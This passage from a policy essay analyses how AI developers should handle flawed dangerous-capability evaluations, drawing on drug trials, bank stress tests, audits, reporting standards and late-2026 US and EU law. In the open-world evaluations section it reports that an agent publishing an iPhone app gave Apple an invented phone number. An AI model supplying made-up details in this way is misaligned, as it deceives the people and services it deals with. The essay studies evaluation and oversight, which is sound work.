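A developer that distrusts dangerous-capability evaluations can still consistently release a model without safeguards if other evidence makes danger unlikely enough. For instance, the model may be clearly weaker than others that people have used for years without serious harm. But the developer has to present that evidence, and it can't rely on scores from tests it has rejected, even just to show that the model is weaker than an older one.

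### Drug trials and bank stress tests

Medicine has faced similar doubts about its tests. Early regulators approved drugs based on small trials that had found no serious side effects, and Kaur recounts that disasters such as thalidomide led to stricter trials with enough participants to detect harm. Researchers still considered trials informative, but concluded that a trial's statistical power limits how strong a claim it can support.

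Drug regulators also accept proxies. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains on Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that the agency may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Carpenter is open to such shortcuts but wants follow-up. He also thinks that companies would run fewer and less rigorous randomised trials if the FDA could not keep drugs off the market.

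A company can't get a drug approved by arguing that its trial was too small to detect harm. It needs approval before it can sell, so doubt about the trial delays the sale. If an AI developer releases models unless a test shows danger, the same kind of doubt speeds up the release. AI developers could bear the burden of uncertainty themselves, as drug companies do, without waiting for better tests.

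The comparison with drug approval is limited because the FDA approves a drug for a particular disease and dose, whereas a general-purpose model has many uses. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on case studies from eight fields and finds useful parallels in genome editing and nanoscience, where regulators struggle to define risk thresholds without knowing how people will use the technology. It also notes that strict testing before release is expensive and slow to adapt. Microsoft develops AI, so it has an interest in how strict the rules are.

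Bank stress tests are closer to dangerous-capability evaluations because they estimate what would happen in a crisis that nobody can stage. A regulator typically supplies a scenario, such as a deep recession, and models how a bank would cope. If the bank would lose too much, the regulator usually makes it keep more capital. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) concedes that no stress test has a perfect design. It recommends using several scenarios, with separate models from banks and supervisors. It also says that more frequent testing is often better but has a cost.

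Officials may not always respond to doubts about a bank stress test by improving it. Turk (2020), in *Stress Testing the Banking Agencies*, warned that reforms by Congress and the first Trump administration had endangered the American tests. More recently, the Federal Reserve proposed letting the public comment on its scenarios. The American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* says public comment could reveal overlooked risks but could also make the tests more predictable, and so easier for banks to prepare for.

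The first American bank stress tests, in 2009, also suggest that having a remedy ready reduces the pressure to pass. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge attributes their rigour partly to the $700 billion that Congress had already given the Treasury, which could use it to rescue banks that failed the tests and could not raise money elsewhere. Regulators are reluctant to publish bad news if they can't contain the damage. Similarly, an AI developer with working safeguards ready before it tests a model can report a dangerous result without having to cancel the release.

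## Specifying the evaluation that should replace a flawed one

A developer that drops a flawed evaluation may promise a better one, but outsiders can hold it to that promise only if it describes the replacement in advance. The description should explain how the replacement will address each sound criticism of the old test.

| Criticism of the old test | What the developer should state about the new one | Example for a trial of help with biology |
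|---|---|---|
| Evaluators tested the model below full strength | The elicitation effort | Refusals removed, and two days of training for participants in using the model |
| The threshold was arbitrary | The threshold, and the response to every possible result | Safeguards stay on unless the whole 95% interval is below a doubling of success |
| The study was too small | The number of participants and the effect it can detect | 430 people per group, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% |
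| The task was a poor proxy | What the test leaves out | Written planning only, so no evidence about laboratory work |
| The model was out of date | When the result expires | After six months, or as soon as customers can fine-tune the model |

The developer has to decide beforehand what it will do about an inconclusive result, because even a good study can produce one. In the trial sketched here, a model that gave no help at all would meet the condition for removing safeguards only about two times in three. The rest of the time, chance would push the upper end of the interval past a doubling. A developer with no rule for that case would make one up after it already knew which answer it preferred.

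A result can expire for the tested model when someone finds a better way to draw out its abilities. As evidence about the developer's next models, it expires at a rate that the developer can estimate:

months until the margin is gone = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level ÷ measured level)

Suppose a model reliably completes five-hour hacking tasks and the developer sets the dangerous level at 20 hours, which is two doublings away. At AISI's estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, new models would reach that level in about nine months, so the developer should schedule the next test well before then.

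### Declaring the assumptions

A developer can meet all these conditions and still rely on an assumption nobody has examined. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts.

For an existing model, they list three main assumptions: evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, a model that fails the proxy task can't do the harmful one, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability. A developer might infer from low troubleshooting scores that its model can't help with a weapon. It would then have to show that attackers need this kind of help from the model and couldn't get it from, for example, an experienced technician.

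Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend these assumptions for misuse if evaluators understand the threat as well as attackers do and have better access to the model. They see no clear way to defend the assumptions about proxies and elicitation for a model acting on its own, which might cause harm in a way that doesn't require the tested skill. Forecasting the abilities of future models requires seven assumptions, and no one can currently justify some of them, including the assumption that warning signs will appear early enough.

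They recommend running evaluations even when the assumptions are unjustified, but not using the results to argue that a model is safe. They also suggest that regulators halt development if a developer's justifications are inadequate. Under that rule, a developer that called its own test invalid would have to stop development, because it would be conceding that an assumption had failed.

The rule might also stop nearly every developer. Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions well. Regulators who don't want a general halt could still require the list of assumptions but respond to a weak defence with a milder consequence, such as requiring the developer to keep safeguards on.

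### Reporting a test so that others can check it

Outside experts can't review a developer's assumptions unless they know what the test involved. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for question sets on chemistry and biology, with 28 criteria and a three-page template. Developers should report which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered that condition beforehand. They should also disclose any notable disagreements and how long staff had to interpret the results before release, to help readers judge whether a deadline influenced the conclusion.

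Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard, which McCaslin and Righetti helped write. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, so each company could improve with little effort by copying the others. But none of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would falsify its conclusions.

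The answer format can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI tested o3 and an earlier model, o1, on an easier format of the VCT with one correct option per question. It reported that both scored 59%, which suggested no progress in virology. When SecureBio later required the models to select every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues also added the human scores missing from the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. They found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three. Their comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

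The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing a test that supports no useful conclusion. The current version also doesn't cover hacking or autonomy, and offers only preliminary guidance on human trials.

### Open-world evaluations

Good reporting makes the gap between a proxy and real harm easier to see but doesn't narrow it. Open-world evaluations are meant to narrow it by having an agent work on one long, messy task, usually in a real setting, and closely studying what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) recommend them as a complement to benchmarks in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Evaluators may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a CAPTCHA.

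Their first test required an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where some credentials were. The run cost about $1,000. Development accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had finished its review. A test of coding alone would not have covered the forms, the privacy policy or the review process, and it would not have revealed that the agent gave Apple an invented phone number.

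Other evaluations of this kind have cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars. In one, agents built with Anthropic's Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. Evaluators can't afford to repeat such tests hundreds of times, so they learn what a model can do at its best but not how often it would succeed. A failure is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model with a 20% chance of completing it will fail two attempts in a row 64% of the time.

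A developer can therefore use an open-world evaluation to look for a dangerous ability after its benchmarks saturate, but one or two failures don't rule that ability out, and so few runs can't rank models reliably. Hacking evaluations have to be less realistic, because evaluators can't let an agent attack real companies. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dry runs and monitoring the agent as it works, which would reduce the risk of such an attack. They also want evaluators to define the ability they are measuring, record every human intervention, analyse and release the logs, and report the cost.

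### Outside audits and embedded evaluators

Readers of these reports still have to trust the developer's account of its own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits by outside experts with access to confidential information, and grades the audits by how much assurance they provide.

| Level | What the audit provides | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
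| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company tells auditors | Yes, at the peak of current practice |
| 2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's word and a view of risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across more of the company | Not yet |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

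Even at level 2, a determined company might deceive its auditors. But an audit would catch many ordinary faults, such as running a test with too few tokens or moving a threshold after seeing the score.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse if an important condition is no longer met. For example, an auditor might find a model's safeguards adequate as long as customers can't fine-tune it. That finding would lapse if the developer later offered fine-tuning.

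A company that chooses and pays its auditor may look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditing and industry. The Decoder reports that Anthropic proposed similar legislation in June 2026. Developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would make it harder to pick the most lenient evaluator.

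Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that Anthropic committed to this arrangement in the autumn and has begun working with such evaluators. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about half a person-year, which gives an idea of the labor involved.

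### Secrecy and burden

Developers have good reason not to publish everything about a weapons-related evaluation, since the details could help an attacker and published questions could leak into training data. But one example question, redacted if necessary, would reveal little. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons without giving an example, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions required reasoning or only recall.

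When details are too dangerous to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. Companies already share secrets under strict terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. A developer that needs to keep a test secret should therefore still let a limited group check it.

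Stating a threshold or naming what a test leaves out takes little more than the time to write it down, but new tests take much more time or money. The WMDP questions cost over $200,000, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a human trial with 430 people per group would be even more expensive. A developer that can't afford such a trial can still make the simpler improvements, and can keep safeguards on if the remaining evidence is too weak to justify removing them.

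### What the law required in late 2026

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. If a test is invalid, the developer can't lawfully skip evaluation altogether. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can comply. Signing it is voluntary, as Georgetown University's research centre CSET notes, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act.

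Signatories to the Code commit to a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before putting a model on the market. The Code invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data" prevents a complete assessment. Developers will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. The Future Society, a policy organisation, says that "state of the art" is meant to change with the technology, so a developer that shows a test is obsolete has made a case for using a better one.

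According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the Code requires elicitation in tests to be at least state of the art and to match the abilities of likely attackers. It also requires qualified outside evaluators to assess the model, unless the developer has already proved the model comparably safe or can't secure any evaluators after reasonable efforts.

The exception for comparable models removes the duty to use outside evaluators, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that it can also excuse a developer from publishing summaries. To qualify, a developer has to compare the new model with one that already complies, partly by their benchmark scores, as the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, so it can't also maintain that benchmarks are uninformative. Signatories may also reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The Code therefore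 allows less testing when good evidence already exists, but not merely because good evidence is hard to get.

California gives developers more freedom. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. A California State Assembly analysis called the approach "very light-touch".

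A developer in California could therefore probably drop a test as invalid unless its framework promised that test. In that case, it would have to run the test or publish a revised framework. A developer that ran no dangerous-capability tests would still have to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, lists further duties, including publishing summaries of the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of "any assessment" of certain catastrophic risks, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. Under that wording, a developer that does few assessments seems to have little to send.

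New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois follow California's approach, and Amodei groups all three as transparency legislation. The rule in New York is therefore probably the same as in California, where a developer can reject a particular test but has to disclose how it manages the risk.

The federal framework of June 2026 is voluntary, so a developer can lawfully decline to take part for any reason, including doubts about the tests' validity. The executive order behind it called for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Declining may still be risky. That June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The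 Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the tests.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

Amodei's November 2026 essay proposes federal law that would leave developers much less choice. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes its main elements. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would run mandatory tests for risks in areas such as biology, hacking and loss of control. All frontier companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.

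The government could also block training, internal use or release if a model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". To slow the automation of AI research, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) put this period at 60 to 90 days in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

Under such a law, developers would no longer choose the tests, so they couldn't avoid one by calling it invalid. But lawmakers would still have to decide what should happen after an inconclusive result. If the government had to prove that a risk was unacceptable, weak tests would make release more likely. In a June essay, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and argued for blocking those that "do not meet high standards of safety", which would put more of the burden of proof on the developer.

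A leaked Anthropic draft from October would have allowed blocking an AI model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Nobody can yet convert a model's score on a biology test into an expected number of deaths, so in biology, whether a model was blocked would often depend on who had the burden of proof.

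David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while companies that make many small custom models can't. If a full assessment hypothetically cost $1 million, it would add 0.1% to the cost of a $1 billion model but double the cost of a $1 million one.

The objection is a good reason to exempt small models or let their developers rely on comparisons with models already assessed, but a poor reason to exempt the frontier developers that Amodei's proposal is about. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify, so an exemption based on size alone could cover some dangerous models.

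Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks responded to Amodei's earlier essay in September by arguing that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. Liability gives a company a reason to test, but a court can award damages only after someone has suffered harm. Amodei wants both liability and an approval regime, and would not let compliance with the new rules protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about liability but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

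Other critics question who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should regulate itself and observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Amodei partly concedes the point in his later essay, arguing that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine who would select, license and pay the evaluators.

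By early December, Congress had not passed any of these measures. VandeHei and Allen report that the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but one policy expert Stanton interviewed expects the administration to veto any regulation.

### A checklist for a replacement plan

- Which conclusion did the old test fail to support, and can the new one support it?
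- Did the developer publish its threshold before testing, along with its response to a high, low or inconclusive result?
- Will the evaluators try at least as hard as the most capable attacker the claim covers?
- If people take part, what is the smallest effect the study can reliably detect, and would a smaller one still matter?
- What does the test leave out, and does that make the model look safer or more dangerous?
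- When does the result expire, and which changes to the model or its release would end it sooner?
- Who outside the company can check the confidential details, and who chose and paid them?
- When will the new test be ready, and which safeguards will apply until then?
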